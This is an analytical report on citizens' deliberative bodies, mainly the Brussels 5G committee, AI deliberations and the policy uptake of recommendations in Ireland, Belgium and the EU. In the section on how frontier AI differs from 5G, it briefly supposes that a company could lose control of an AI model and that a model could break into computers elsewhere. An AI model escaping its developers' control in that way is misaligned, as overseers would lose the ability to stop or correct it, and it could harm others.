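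## How have citizens handled technical risk, including AI?

In 2021 the first Brussels deliberative committee recommended a limit on radiation from mobile phone antennas, and the regional parliament later passed a law that set almost exactly the same limit. The committee is the closest precedent for a mixed body on frontier AI, because citizens and legislators had to decide together how cautious to be about a disputed technology. Deliberations on AI itself have mostly involved citizens without legislators, and have dealt more with how hospitals, public services and society should use AI than with the dangers of the most capable models.

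### Why Brussels asked about 5G

Mobile network antennas emit radio waves, which heat body tissue if they are strong enough. Governments therefore limit how strong the waves can be in public places, usually in volts per metre (V/m). In early 2021, Brussels allowed 6 V/m and Flanders allowed 20 V/m. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body independent of governments, recommended a maximum of 41.2 V/m.

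Brussels' radiation limit was too strict for 5G. A study that the region requested in 2018 concluded that the limit would have to change, according to *Have the radiation standards been adjusted*, by the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT. But many residents were suspicious of 5G. Some protested in March 2021 that it would double the city's data traffic and digital energy use, and conspiracy theories spread online. One member of the citizens' committee hoped the experts would bring clarity because "it is difficult to find accurate information about it", according to *Brussels first citizens’ committee to tackle 5G issue*, in The Brussels Times.

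The political parties chose the subject. The CDH, a centrist opposition party, proposed it first, and the six governing parties then proposed it together. Vrydagh and colleagues report that on 12 February 2021, 47 legislators voted to set up the committee and 36 abstained.

Members were told that 5G was coming to Belgium and asked how they wanted it introduced in Brussels, taking into account the environment, health, the economy, jobs and technology. They were not asked whether Brussels should have 5G at all. However, the 6 V/m limit was the main obstacle to 5G, so members who opposed 5G could have recommended keeping the limit.

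### What the committee recommended

About 1,200 of the 10,000 residents invited were willing to take part. The 45 citizens chosen worked with the 15 legislators from 29 April to 5 June. The support committee picked two specialists in the subject to join it, based on their complementary expertise and the need to balance French and Dutch speakers. They supervised the information members received and helped choose the other experts. Before the deliberations, members got information sheets by experts and people working in the field, with a range of positions.

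The plan set aside four full working days and gave the experts part of the first. Members would discuss recommendations on the second and third days, then draft them and vote on the fourth. *Brussels’ citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout*, in The Brussels Times, describes weeks of testimony before the debate began, which is hard to reconcile with this plan. Press accounts do not name the experts, so they give little idea of how well critics of 5G were represented.

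The committee made 43 recommendations, according to *Brussels inches towards easing 5G radiation rules* (2021), an article on the trade site Telecoms.com. The most important was to raise the limit from 6 to 14.5 V/m, and an amendment made clear that this was a maximum. Members also wanted an independent body, partly funded by the operators, to monitor the health effects of radiation. They proposed a single approach to municipal levies on antennas, based on the polluter-pays principle.

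The committee recognised that the evidence was incomplete and also proposed looking into 5G-free zones, so that researchers could compare health and the environment inside and outside them. The comparison would probably have been weak, because people move around a city all day and a small zone contains too few people to reveal a rare illness.

The press accounts don't give the votes on each recommendation. Since only the legislators' votes counted, the fact that the limit passed doesn't show how many of the citizens wanted it.

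### How cautious was the new limit?

The limits differ more in power than in field strength, because the power a radio wave carries rises with the square of its field strength. If *E* is the field strength in V/m and *S* is the power passing through each square metre in watts, then *S* = *E*²/377. Most of the figures below come from *Arrêt n° 132/2024* (2024), a judgment by Belgium's constitutional court on the law that followed. The last column compares each level with the field strength above which researchers have observed tissue heating.

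| Limit or level (at 900 MHz) | Field (V/m) | Power (W/m²) | Times below the heating level, by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels before the change | 6 | 0.096 | about 2,370 |
| Brussels after the change, indoors | 9.19 | 0.224 | about 1,010 |
| Brussels after the change, outdoors | 14.57 | 0.564 | about 400 |
| Flanders in 2021 | 20 | 1.06 | about 210 |
| ICNIRP guideline | 41.2 | 4.50 | about 50 |
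| Heating of tissue observed above this level | 292 | 226 | 1 |

The outdoor limit rose by a factor of 2.4 in field strength, or 5.9 in power. Opponents said it had risen more than twentyfold, apparently because they compared it with the 2007 limit, which parliament had already relaxed in 2014. Citizens could get very different impressions of the same decision depending on which figure an expert used in a briefing.

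All the limits in the table are far below the level at which researchers have observed harm. So the members were deciding how large a safety margin to keep against effects that nobody had demonstrated, and how much inconvenience to accept in return. According to a French review of 5G policy on the government website Vie publique, ICNIRP bases its limits only on established harmful effects. Someone who fears an undiscovered effect can reasonably want a stricter limit, but nobody can work out from physics alone how much stricter it should be.

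The government argued that without a higher limit, operators would need many more antennas to run 5G alongside older networks. That would raise prices, use more materials and provoke objections from people living nearby.

The figure of 14.5 V/m also left out much of the detail. It applies at 900 MHz, but much of 5G runs at around 3.5 GHz, where the law allows 1.2539 W/m² outdoors, or about 21.7 V/m. The limit also covers all antennas together, so inspectors divide the power at each frequency by its limit, and the sum of the results must not exceed 1.

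Suppose the antennas around a playground produce 0.2 W/m² at 900 MHz and 0.5 W/m² at 3.5 GHz. The total is 0.2/0.5635 + 0.5/1.2539, or about 0.75, which is below the legal limit of 1. If another operator adds 0.4 W/m² at 3.5 GHz, the total rises to about 1.07, and the operators have to reduce their power. A maximum can therefore restrict the number of antennas in one place, which was part of its purpose. Members could judge whether they wanted that protection without doing the calculation, but they had to trust specialists to turn their number into a workable rule.

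### What government and parliament did

The Brussels government approved the increase within two months, according to Telecompaper's *Brussels region approves increase in RF limits to allow for 5G roll-out* (2021). In October 2021 ministers approved a draft law setting limits of 14.57 V/m outdoors and 9.19 V/m indoors. The environment minister, Alain Maron, said the draft law fleshed out the committee's essential recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels government approves increase in 5G radiation standards*.

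Officials then consulted advisory councils and a committee of radiation experts, and commissioned an environmental assessment. Ministers approved the draft again in 2022 and announced a public inquiry for August and September, according to *Brussels Region moves toward raising the emission standard for 5G*, also in The Brussels Times. The region's new law is dated 2 March 2023, almost 21 months after the committee's final vote. Mobile Europe's *Brussels will finally get 5G from September* reports that operators could then apply for licences, but that covering the whole capital might take another year.

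The government followed the committee closely on the radiation limit, and was stricter indoors, but did less about some of the other recommendations. The Government of the Brussels-Capital Region's *Preliminary draft of the ordinance amending the ordinance of 1st March 2007* cites the committee's recommendations, but it does not set up a health monitoring body funded by the operators, create 5G-free zones or standardise municipal levies. The government may have dealt with these elsewhere. The draft strengthens the existing committee of radiation experts, which would give an opinion on every future change to the law and have its annual report sent to parliament.

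The limit was also not quite the absolute maximum that members had asked for. The law does not apply in emergencies, because mobile networks in Brussels were overloaded for hours after the terrorist attacks of March 2016 and a parliamentary inquiry recommended allowing more capacity in a crisis. The draft also let the total field exceed the limit in places where radio and television transmitters contribute to it, up to 0.0065 per cent of the region's ground and building surfaces.

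Two associations challenged the law, as did three residents who said that electromagnetic waves made them ill. The Belgian constitution forbids legislatures from significantly reducing environmental protection without reasonable justification. The opponents cited recommendations from Belgium's Superior Health Council, as well as Swedish studies from 2023 that reported serious symptoms in healthy people living near 5G antennas.

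The Cour constitutionnelle rejected the challenge in November 2024. It applied the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a possible danger to health before it is fully proven. The judges noted that the new limits were still about eight to twenty times stricter than ICNIRP's, measured by power. They also found good reasons for 5G, including better emergency services and public transport. They relied on the environmental assessment and international guidelines and did not mention the deliberative committee.

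The committee probably did not cause the increase by itself. The regulator had called for a change three years earlier and warned that 4G networks might become congested. The governing parties had chosen the topic because new rules were due soon. The committee may have influenced the level of the limit and the insistence on a maximum, but it could also have taken the figure of 14.5 from earlier technical work. Its clearest contribution was political, because ministers could point to a decision by residents as well as legislators when they relaxed a rule that many people saw as protecting their health.

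### Deliberations on AI

Most deliberations on AI have been further removed from legislation and have covered broader questions. The table compares three mini-publics with an event in Edinburgh that brought together stakeholders (people with a connection to the subject) rather than citizens chosen by lot.

| Event | Participants | Time | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' jury | 24 citizens | September to December 2024 | AI in healthcare | 25 recommendations |
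| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland | 40 citizens | November 2025 | The role of AI in society | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, Washington | 40 residents | Three weekends | AI in local government | 35 recommendations |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange | 99 stakeholders | One day in March 2026 | AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

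IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, organised the Irish jury. The jurors called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation to ensure that the health sector uses it ethically, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They based their recommendations on the belief that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans.

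The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with Demoscan, a project that runs citizens' panels, and a research group at the University of Geneva. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland and published the assembly and survey results in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the underlying question as what role people want AI to play in society.

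The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI* describes the Edinburgh event as a structured discussion informed by experts, with contributions from several of the university's AI researchers. Stakeholders often know more than citizens chosen by lot and can produce useful ideas in a day. But they do not represent the population, and some have a professional interest in more spending on AI research or skills. The views of the 99 participants are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people would conclude after studying the evidence. The university announced the results under the headline *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

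Ireland may hold a larger deliberation. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that in December 2025, after hearings over five months, the Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology. The committee's 85 recommendations also included a national register of AI risks. It repeated the call for an assembly in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, said an assembly could consider how Ireland should deal with changes in education, healthcare and public services, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government agrees, it will have to decide whether to include legislators, as in 2012, or leave them out, as in 2016.

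### Did members learn, and could anyone act on their advice?

To show that members learned something, organisers would have to test their knowledge before and after the deliberation. The Brussels rules require only a questionnaire in which members report how the process went.

The 5G committee's recommendations are some indirect evidence that its members learned. Despite the conspiracy theories, they chose to relax the limit and asked for monitoring in case they were wrong, which looks like a reasoned response to the evidence. But the legislators' votes decided the result, and some members may have supported 5G from the start.

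The organisers could put the Swiss survey's questions to the 40 members before and after they deliberated, and compare both sets of answers with those of the 734 residents. This would show whether members began with typical views and how far deliberation changed those views. It would measure opinions rather than knowledge, but it would be more informative than asking members whether they felt better informed.

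Brussels also had the advantage that its question could be answered with a number. The government could put 14.5 V/m into a draft law almost unchanged, and an inspector could check whether operators complied. The Irish jury's central principle, that AI must always work alongside humans, is harder to turn into a rule. It could mean that a doctor must check every scan an AI system reads, or only that a doctor must be able to overrule the system. Checking every scan could cancel out most of the time saved, but a busy doctor who only has the power to overrule might approve everything.

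General principles are still useful because legislators can learn from them what people care about, but they leave the difficult choices to whoever writes the rules. A body that wants more influence could ask a drafter to turn each principle into two or three possible rules, and then vote on those. The Brussels committee's other proposals needed this too, because a recommendation to look into 5G-free zones, for instance, is easy to accept without acting on it.

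The subjects of these AI deliberations gave members little reason to discuss catastrophic risk or loss of control. A jury on healthcare or a panel on county services would have had to go beyond its task to consider whether a company should train a more dangerous model. The four themes that the University of Edinburgh lists for its event include neither risk. The Swiss question was broad enough to include both, but a group asked about the role of AI in society has many other topics to discuss that are more familiar, such as jobs, schools and privacy.

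Sponsors' reasons for these choices are understandable. A county government can change how its staff use AI, and a health platform can lobby for a regulator, but neither can decide whether a company may train a frontier model. So when a panel's recommendations don't mention catastrophic risk, that isn't evidence that citizens dismiss it, because they may never have heard from an expert on the subject.

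### How frontier AI differs from 5G

The Brussels members could choose a limit because scientists had agreed on what to measure. Frontier AI has no measure comparable to volts per metre. A government can measure the computing power used to train a model, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. It can also use scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, but a low score may mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. As Khan found, there is no accepted way to measure how close a system is to escaping human control.

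AI also has no known threshold like the 292 V/m above which researchers have observed heating. ICNIRP could set its guideline fifty times lower than that, by power, and Brussels could add a further margin. Nobody can set a similar margin for humans losing control of an AI system, because nobody knows at what level that would happen. If experts give members of an AI body a scale with a danger threshold, the members should ask what the threshold is based on.

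Compliance is also easier to check for antennas than for AI models. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a radio field in the street. The Brussels draft also included a public register of antennas, which would help residents complain about suspected breaches. Operators would have to be able to show at any time that they were complying, and to hand over network data within 20 days of a request. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an unreleased AI model. A mixed body could recommend similar duties for AI companies, but it would have to do its own work before those duties existed.

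If Brussels had set its limit too high, operators could have turned down their antennas. Any harm already done might have been permanent, but the exposure would have stopped. A company can also stop running an AI model that is still under its control, but many people worry that it could lose that control. For the same reason, the committee's idea of comparing areas with and without 5G doesn't work as well for AI. A company can release a model to a few users first and watch for ordinary faults, but this would offer little protection if the model could break into computers elsewhere.

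The two subjects also change at different speeds. Brussels took almost 21 months to turn the recommendation into law, and the court case lasted until late 2024. Radio waves behaved the same way throughout, so the committee's reasoning was still valid at the end. A limit based on the abilities of today's AI models could be out of date much sooner. It would need regular review, perhaps by the same members, who would already know the background.

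Despite these differences, the science had not settled the 5G question, and citizens had something to contribute. ICNIRP's guideline allowed almost seven times the field strength that Brussels did, and the law permitted many limits in between. According to the environmental assessment, the increase slightly raised the risk of effects that nobody had yet demonstrated. People with the same evidence could disagree about whether better mobile service was worth that risk, and the committee gave a usable answer. A body on frontier AI would face the same kind of choice, but with a much wider range of possible harm and much poorer evidence about how likely it is.

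## Do the recommendations become policy?

Some recommendations become policy, but often late and in a weaker form than the members wanted. Ireland's Constitutional Convention led to same-sex marriage, but most of the constitutional changes it proposed never reached the voters. Legislators who have sat in mixed bodies tend to defend the results in parliament. It is much less clear that this leads governments to adopt more recommendations, since a government that sets up a mixed body may already intend to act.

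### Why uptake is hard to count

The obvious measure of uptake is the share of a body's recommendations that governments and parliaments adopt. For the Irish Convention, that share depends heavily on when and how people counted.

The blog politicalreform.ie, which has links to Ireland's political science association, tracked the government's responses to the Irish Constitutional Convention's recommendations. Its post *The government continues to slight the work of the Constitutional Convention* (2015) reports that by May 2015 the government had accepted five of 40 recommendations, rejected five, not yet answered 16, and deferred, ignored or replied ambiguously to the other 14. The blog's *Final report card on the governments reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016) reports that by January 2016 the government had accepted seven (17 per cent), rejected seven and deferred 41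 per cent. Yet in the blog's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (July 2018), David Farrell, the Convention's former research director, found at least some progress in eight of its ten subject areas.

Parliament had reformed its procedures in the meantime, so part of the improvement was real. But Farrell had also counted subjects instead of recommendations, and he defined progress generously, including a referendum that voters had rejected and several that the government had only promised.

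Recommendations also differ in importance. Farrell's table lists 38, the same as the official total given by the Citizens' Assembly (2023). Twelve concern parliamentary procedure and two concern same-sex marriage, so a simple count gives procedure six times as much weight. Some recommendations require no action, such as the Convention's advice not to shorten the president's term, which the government accepted in 2013. Others cover things officials already do or plan to do, and adopting those shows only that the members agreed with the government.

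Partial adoption is even harder to score. The Convention made ten recommendations on the electoral system. The government promised to set up an electoral commission, said the commission would deal with four of the others, and rejected five. The government's score is five out of ten if referrals count as adoption, but if only finished work counts, it was zero until the commission was set up in 2023.

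### Ireland's record up to 2026

The Irish government had to answer each recommendation in parliament within four months. If it accepted one that needed a referendum, it also had to say when it expected to hold the vote, according to the Oireachtas' *Report of the Convention on the Constitution* (2013). It answered the first report just in time but did not answer the last four until January 2016, almost two years after the Convention's final meeting.

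The government did not put every change it accepted to a vote. Eighteen of the 38 recommendations required a change to the constitution, which only voters can approve. The government accepted six constitutional changes but held referendums on only two of them before it left office, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention on the Constitution*. The table shows what has happened to the main proposals since.

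| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | Voters approved it in May 2015, with 62.1 per cent in favour |
| Lower the minimum age for presidential candidates | Voters rejected it on the same day, with 73.1 per cent against |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution | Voters approved it in October 2018, with almost 65 per cent in favour |
| Change the clause on women's place in the home | Voters rejected the government's replacement in March 2024, with 73.9 per cent against |
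| Reform parliamentary procedure | Parliament adopted most of the proposals in June 2016 |
| Set up an electoral commission | The commission came into being in February 2023 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | The government accepted it in 2013 and dropped the referendum in 2015 |
| Let citizens outside the state vote for president | Governments have repeatedly promised or considered a referendum |
| Strengthen economic, social and cultural rights | The government rejected it |

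A mixed body's proposal can fail even when the government does what the body asks, as happened with the proposal on presidential candidates. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2020), a study based on 44 interviews and 48 days of observation, reports that the marriage vote overshadowed it. Most voters learned of the second question only when they arrived to vote. The Convention's politicians had helped make both proposals, but this did not lead to a campaign for both.

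The government agreed with the Convention on lowering the voting age but never held a referendum on it. In January 2015 ministers ruled out referendums on the voting age and blasphemy during their term, according to ConstitutionNet's *Ireland* (2015). A later government revived the blasphemy referendum. In 2024, lowering the voting age was still only a research priority for the new Electoral Commission, according to The Irish Times' *Lowering voting age and electronic voting on Electoral Commission’s research agenda* (2024).

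Votes in presidential elections for citizens outside the state have been delayed the longest. A later government announced a referendum in Government of Ireland's *Announcement by the Taoiseach, Voting Rights in Presidential Elections for Irish Citizens*, and planned it for 2019. It backed away because of Brexit, and the pandemic then made the subject even less of a priority. The 2020 coalition promised a referendum again, but the next government's programme, agreed in January 2025, left it out, according to IrishCentral. Late that year a minister said the government was "reflecting" on whether this should be its next referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Diaspora referendum to extend voting rights for presidential elections is being considered*.

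The idea has since gained support in a narrower form. In spring 2026 an opposition bill to let Irish citizens in Northern Ireland vote for president passed its second stage, according to Aontú's *All-Ireland Presidential Voting Bill passes 2nd stage* (2026). In November the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, said he wanted progress before the next presidential election, in 2032. But Slugger O'Toole's *Tánaiste Simon Harris says Irish citizens in the north should be allowed* (2026) quotes him as referring to citizens "on the island of Ireland", which leaves out those living overseas. A referendum on those terms, if passed, would carry out half of the recommendation almost two decades after it was made.

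The procedural reforms were much easier to adopt. Parliament could change its own rules without a referendum, and reforms such as electing the speaker by secret ballot gave ordinary legislators more influence. When legislators can act alone and stand to gain, a recommendation has a good chance of becoming policy, whoever made it.

### The 2024 referendum on care

The mixed Convention made two recommendations about the constitution's clause on women's role in the home. The government preferred simply to delete the clause and proposed a referendum for October 2018, but did not hold one then. A citizen-only assembly on gender equality took up the subject in 2020–2021. The official announcement, *Government approves proposals for two referendums on 8 March 2024* (Citizens' Assembly, 2023), credits that assembly for the 2024 vote. The proposal's defeat in that vote therefore belongs partly to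 the record of both kinds of body.

Neither of them wrote the text that voters saw. The gender equality assembly wanted the state to have stronger obligations to support care in families and wider society. The government's amendment covered only care within the family, which the state would "strive" to support (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Officials had worried about the cost. Minutes quoted in The Irish Times' *Official records show costs row over care referendum wording* (2024) record a warning that a stronger version would make judges more likely to get involved in how the state distributes resources. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, defended leaving those choices to elected politicians.

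The government also had advice from a special parliamentary committee, which had studied the assembly's report and produced its own wording. The committee's former chair, Bacik (2023), complained in *Concerns about Government's approach to wording of equality referendums* that ministers had departed from that wording too. The assembly's work had supporters in parliament, including a party leader, but the government still changed it. After the vote, Farrell criticised the "dismissive treatment" of both the assembly and the committee, as quoted in *"No" in referendums on gender equality*.

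The original wording might also have failed. In a survey for the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), 24 per cent of those who voted No on care, or about 18 per cent of all voters, said the wording was unclear. If they had all voted Yes, support would have risen from 26 to about 44 per cent, still short of a majority. Some other No voters may have wanted a stronger text, but it could also have lost some of the Yes voters. McMorrow reports that the No vote on care was the highest in any Irish referendum, just above that in the referendum on presidential candidates.

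### Citizen-only assemblies in Canada and France

The citizen-only assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario had a stronger guarantee than the Irish Convention. Before knowing what the assemblies would propose, both provincial governments promised to put the proposals to the voters, so ministers could not shelve them or weaken their wording.

In British Columbia, 58 per cent voted for the new electoral system, but the rules required 60 per cent. In Ontario, only 37 per cent voted in favour. Under Ireland's simple-majority rule, British Columbia would have changed its electoral system, and people would probably now cite its assembly as proof that citizens can succeed without politicians.

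The major parties' silence probably did harm, but they were silent in both campaigns, so it cannot explain why the results were 21 points apart. It also doesn't show that a mixed body would have done better. The Irish proposal on presidential candidates came from a body that was one-third politicians, and few voters heard about it either. The Dutch assembly on electoral reform had no guarantee of a referendum, and the government rejected its proposal without a vote.

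The French climate convention is the usual example of a government letting citizens down. In an article for Democracy Technologies, Victor Lauret and Stephen Boucher write that France adopted only 12 per cent of the convention's measures unchanged. Both work for Dreamocracy, the company that ran the meetings of Wallonia's mixed committee, and they use the figure to argue for mixed bodies. They do not explain who counted or what "unchanged" means, so the figure is only a rough guide.

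Counting only unchanged recommendations is also a very strict test, and the Irish Convention would do little better on a similar one. Irish voters have approved two of the 18 constitutional changes it recommended, or 11 per cent. By January 2016 the government had accepted 17 per cent of all its recommendations, but had not yet carried out some of those. These percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which body had more influence. But comparing the French 12 per cent with Ireland's success with same-sex marriage is misleading, because the French figure is an average and same-sex marriage was the Irish Convention's best result.

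### The duty to answer in Belgium

Belgian parliaments' rules include a follow-up procedure for deliberative committees' recommendations. In Wallonia, a parliamentary committee examines the recommendations before the full parliament does. Legislators must give reasons for what they do with each one, but they are free to reject it.

In autumn 2021, 24 citizens and 12 legislators from the French-speaking parliament in Brussels discussed what part residents should play in preventing and managing crises. They unanimously adopted 22 recommendations. About 11 months later, 17 of the citizens returned to hear what had happened to the recommendations (Plovie, 2022, *Suivi des recommandations édictées par la commission délibérative relative à la thématique*).

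Twelve of the 22 recommendations were for the French Community Commission, the authority this parliament oversees. The Commission had the power to act on eight of them and could only support the other four. The remaining recommendations were for the Brussels region, the federal government or the municipalities. The uptake rate could therefore be 36 per cent of all the recommendations (eight of 22) or 67 per cent of those for the Commission (eight of 12). Both figures are generous, because the government was still preparing action plans for the eight.

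The government had already decided to open first-aid courses at one of its campuses to more civil servants, to associations and to the public. During the pandemic, authorities had already followed the recommendation to speak with one voice in a crisis. The proposal for a reserve of volunteer firefighters failed. The responsible minister said the region had considered the idea before and chosen professionals because of its dense population and difficult traffic.

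The recommendation on a crisis communication plan shows how a government can accept most of a proposal but leave out its main point. The members asked the authorities to involve citizens in writing the plan. The official in charge replied that a coming revision would include the recommendation, but that federal rules made her solely responsible for the drafting. A generous evaluator could count this as adoption, even though citizens would not help write the plan.

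Legislators did much of the work of following up on the recommendations. Two produced a sheet on the progress of every recommendation, and others used parliamentary questions to make ministers respond. In the municipality of Forest, where three members of the parliament also sat on the local council, the council passed a motion on the recommendations. Citizens from an assembly without legislators could have written to the council but not tabled a motion.

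The citizens were mostly pleased. One group's spokesperson was glad their work had not been ignored, but another complained that some municipalities were slow to reply and wanted faster action. The main limit was that many recommendations were addressed to authorities that had never agreed to answer them. A national body on frontier AI would have the same problem if it made recommendations about companies based abroad.

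In Wallonia, the parliament debated its committee's recommendations in April 2024. Lauret and Boucher report that every legislator who had taken part in the committee defended both the process and the proposals. The committee's chair, Marie-Martine Schyns, promised that the legislators would be "guardians of the recommendations" wherever they were after the June elections.

It is unclear whether they kept that promise. The new parliament kept the rules on deliberative committees, but this does not show that the new government carried out the first committee's proposals. Relying on legislators as champions is generally vulnerable to election timing, because some lose their seats, others become ministers with different priorities, and a speech is easy to make two months before an election.

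### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The largest attempt to mix citizens and legislators was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which the European Union held from May 2021 to May 2022. It began with four citizen-only panels of about 200 people each, chosen by lot from across the EU. Each panel met three times and sent its recommendations, along with some of its members, to a plenary that also included politicians.

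*Legal and Constitutional Reflections on the Conference on the Future of Europe* (Fabbrini, 2024) reports that the conference's plenary had 449 members. They came from the European Parliament, national parliaments, the Council (which represents the member states' governments), the European Commission, the citizens' panels, regional bodies and civil society. Citizens from the panels served as chairs and spokespersons of its nine working groups. After seven meetings, the plenary endorsed 49 proposals containing 326 detailed recommendations.

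The citizens' consent counted differently from the politicians'. Representatives of the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments reached a consensus on the proposals, while the citizens "expressed their positions", according to the official announcement in WiredGov's *Future of Europe* (2022). An executive board of nine politicians and officials then published the conclusions.

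In *Study on the Citizens' Panels as part of the Conference*, Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022) found that citizens expected their contributions to be central to the plenary, while the politicians did not. They recommend training politicians as well as citizens for such meetings. They also found that citizens expected the EU to deal with matters outside its powers, much as the Brussels members had addressed authorities that their parliament did not control.

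The boldest proposals required EU treaty changes, which every member state has to approve. They included giving the EU more power over health policy and ending the national veto on most issues. The European Parliament asked for a convention to revise the treaties in June 2022 and published detailed amendments in November 2023. Six governments said they were open to necessary changes, and France and Ireland took a similar view. The European Council, where the heads of government meet, asked only for an effective follow-up in accordance with the treaties. By December 2024, Fabbrini writes, the reform process had stalled.

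The Conference did help make citizen participation more regular. It had proposed holding citizens' assemblies periodically, and the Commission's president announced further panels on important issues. These panels needed no treaty change and took no power from any government.

The Parliament's enthusiasm is only weak evidence that legislators champion what they have helped to write. The Parliament had good reason to support the proposals anyway, because it would have gained from several of them, such as one letting it call an EU-wide referendum in exceptional cases. Its support also could not overcome the reluctance of governments that would have lost their vetoes, even though governments had been represented in the plenary too.

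### Does including legislators raise uptake?

Supporters of mixed bodies argue that legislators who help write recommendations feel responsible for them and then persuade their colleagues. In *People with Politicians*, Suiter, Farrell and colleagues surveyed Irish politicians who had taken part in the Convention and others who had not, and found that those who took part came to champion its recommendations. The researchers add that the citizens' presence helped, because hesitant parties could point to the public nature of the process.

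In *Symposium*, the lawyer Laura Cahillane makes a similar case by comparing two Irish bodies. Politicians who had sat in the Convention felt some ownership of its reports, and parliament discussed them seriously. The citizen-only assembly of 2016–2018 drew attention for its work on abortion, but she writes that nobody in parliament championed its four other subjects.

This is reasonable evidence that members speak up for their work, but weaker evidence that the government changed its policy as a result. Many of the Convention's politicians had volunteered, so some may have supported reform before they joined. *People with Politicians* was written by four political scientists who had also advised the Convention, which gave them a stake in its reputation.

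The comparison with the citizen-only assembly is also less favourable to mixing than it seems. By July 2018 a parliamentary committee was already considering the assembly's climate report. The government had not reacted to the other three reports, but two of them were less than a month old. The mixed Convention had finished more than four years earlier, yet Farrell found no apparent progress on its recommendations about women in politics.

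Ireland's abortion reform is the strongest evidence that a body does not need legislators among its members. The citizen-only assembly went further than most politicians expected, and Varadkar at first doubted that the public would follow it. Demonstrators urged the government to listen to the assembly, and a parliamentary committee studied its report and reached similar conclusions. In 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved the change, a larger majority than for same-sex marriage.

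Governments may also choose a mixed body when they already intend to act. One of Ireland's governing parties wanted same-sex marriage before the Convention met, and the Brussels parties needed new radiation limits before the 5G committee proposed the limit that became law. Irish politicians did not join the body that considered abortion, a much riskier subject. If legislators join only when a subject is politically safe, more of the recommendations from mixed bodies will become policy even if the legislators contribute nothing.

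Legislators could also raise the adoption rate by discouraging proposals that the government would refuse. In Wallonia the organisers invited them to voice doubts about whether ideas were feasible, and one legislator warned the others about a recommendation he found far-fetched. Suppose a citizen-only assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts five. If a mixed body dropped ten of the 20 after its legislators objected, and the government adopted the same five, the rate would double from 25 to 50 per cent with no change in policy. The improvement would be real if the legislators had instead helped to rewrite some of the ten to make them workable.

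Courant rejects the claim that including politicians makes recommendations impossible to refuse, and the Irish record supports him. Including them could still make recommendations more likely to be adopted. To test this, a parliament could choose several comparable subjects, assign each by lot to a mixed or citizen-only body, and set the same deadline for replying to each body. Before each body met, independent researchers would record what the government already planned. They would also record every proposal that members dropped, to tell whether mixed bodies persuade the government to accept more proposals or just filter out those it would refuse.

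Parliaments can get some of the benefit of a mixed body without seating legislators among the citizens. They can send a citizen-only assembly's report to a committee with a deadline, as Ireland did on abortion, and name two legislators to track each recommendation, as in Brussels. This approach has limits. In the case of Ireland's care referendum, a committee supported the assembly's recommendation but failed to persuade the ministers who wrote the final text.

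## Does the wider public accept what such bodies decide?

Most people outside a mini-public seem willing to let it advise, but few want it to make binding decisions. A Belgian survey and a German experiment both found more support for including politicians than for leaving them out. That support could easily change, because many people have never thought about the question.

People can judge a body by who takes part, how it reaches decisions and what results. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* applies a version of this scheme to Ireland, in which input legitimacy includes representation and an open agenda, throughput legitimacy includes the quality of participation and decision-making, and output legitimacy includes public endorsement and government follow-up. Someone could think a Brussels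 committee is well chosen and well run but still object that the citizens' votes have no formal effect.

### Members and everyone else

People who have sat in a mixed body usually speak well of it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *New form of Citizens Assembly* reports that, on average across the first five Brussels committees, 97 per cent of members found the debates respectful and 82 per cent of citizens felt they understood the political system better. Two of its three authors had addresses at a Brussels parliament that uses these committees. The citizens had also volunteered, so their answers are a poor guide to what other residents think. Even taking part may have little effect, since trust in political institutions barely changed among the citizens in the Turku experiment.

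People outside these bodies have much less information to judge them by. Ireland is unusual in that about two-thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–2018 assembly, and about half could identify its main features. In the United States, Már and Gastil (2021) found that voters were on average unsure about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them. Explaining the design did not increase trust, and learning that a panel had heard balanced testimony from both political sides may even have lowered it. Information from mini-publics still improved voters' knowledge and changed some votes, largely regardless of whether the voters trusted mini-publics.

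### Do people want politicians among the members?

In 2017, Belgian researchers asked citizens and legislators about two possible chambers of parliament, one made up entirely of citizens chosen by lot and one mixing such citizens with elected politicians. Vandamme, Jacquet and colleagues (2018) report in *Intercameral Relations in a Bicameral Elected and Sortition Legislature* that 47 per cent of the 966 citizens favoured the mixed chamber and about a quarter opposed it. Only 29 per cent favoured the all-citizen chamber, and 40 per cent opposed it.

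The mixed chamber was the more popular idea, but it did not have majority support. The survey gave no details of how it would work and no arguments for or against it, and more than a quarter of citizens were neutral. Those opinions could easily change once people saw a real proposal.

Jacquet, Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), in *Sortition, its advocates and its critics*, used the same survey to examine who supported each idea. The more strongly citizens agreed that "voting makes no sense because parties do what they want anyway", the more likely they were to favour sortition in any form. People with high incomes were less likely to favour it. A mixed chamber therefore appealed most to people unhappy with elections, even though it would still have included elected politicians.

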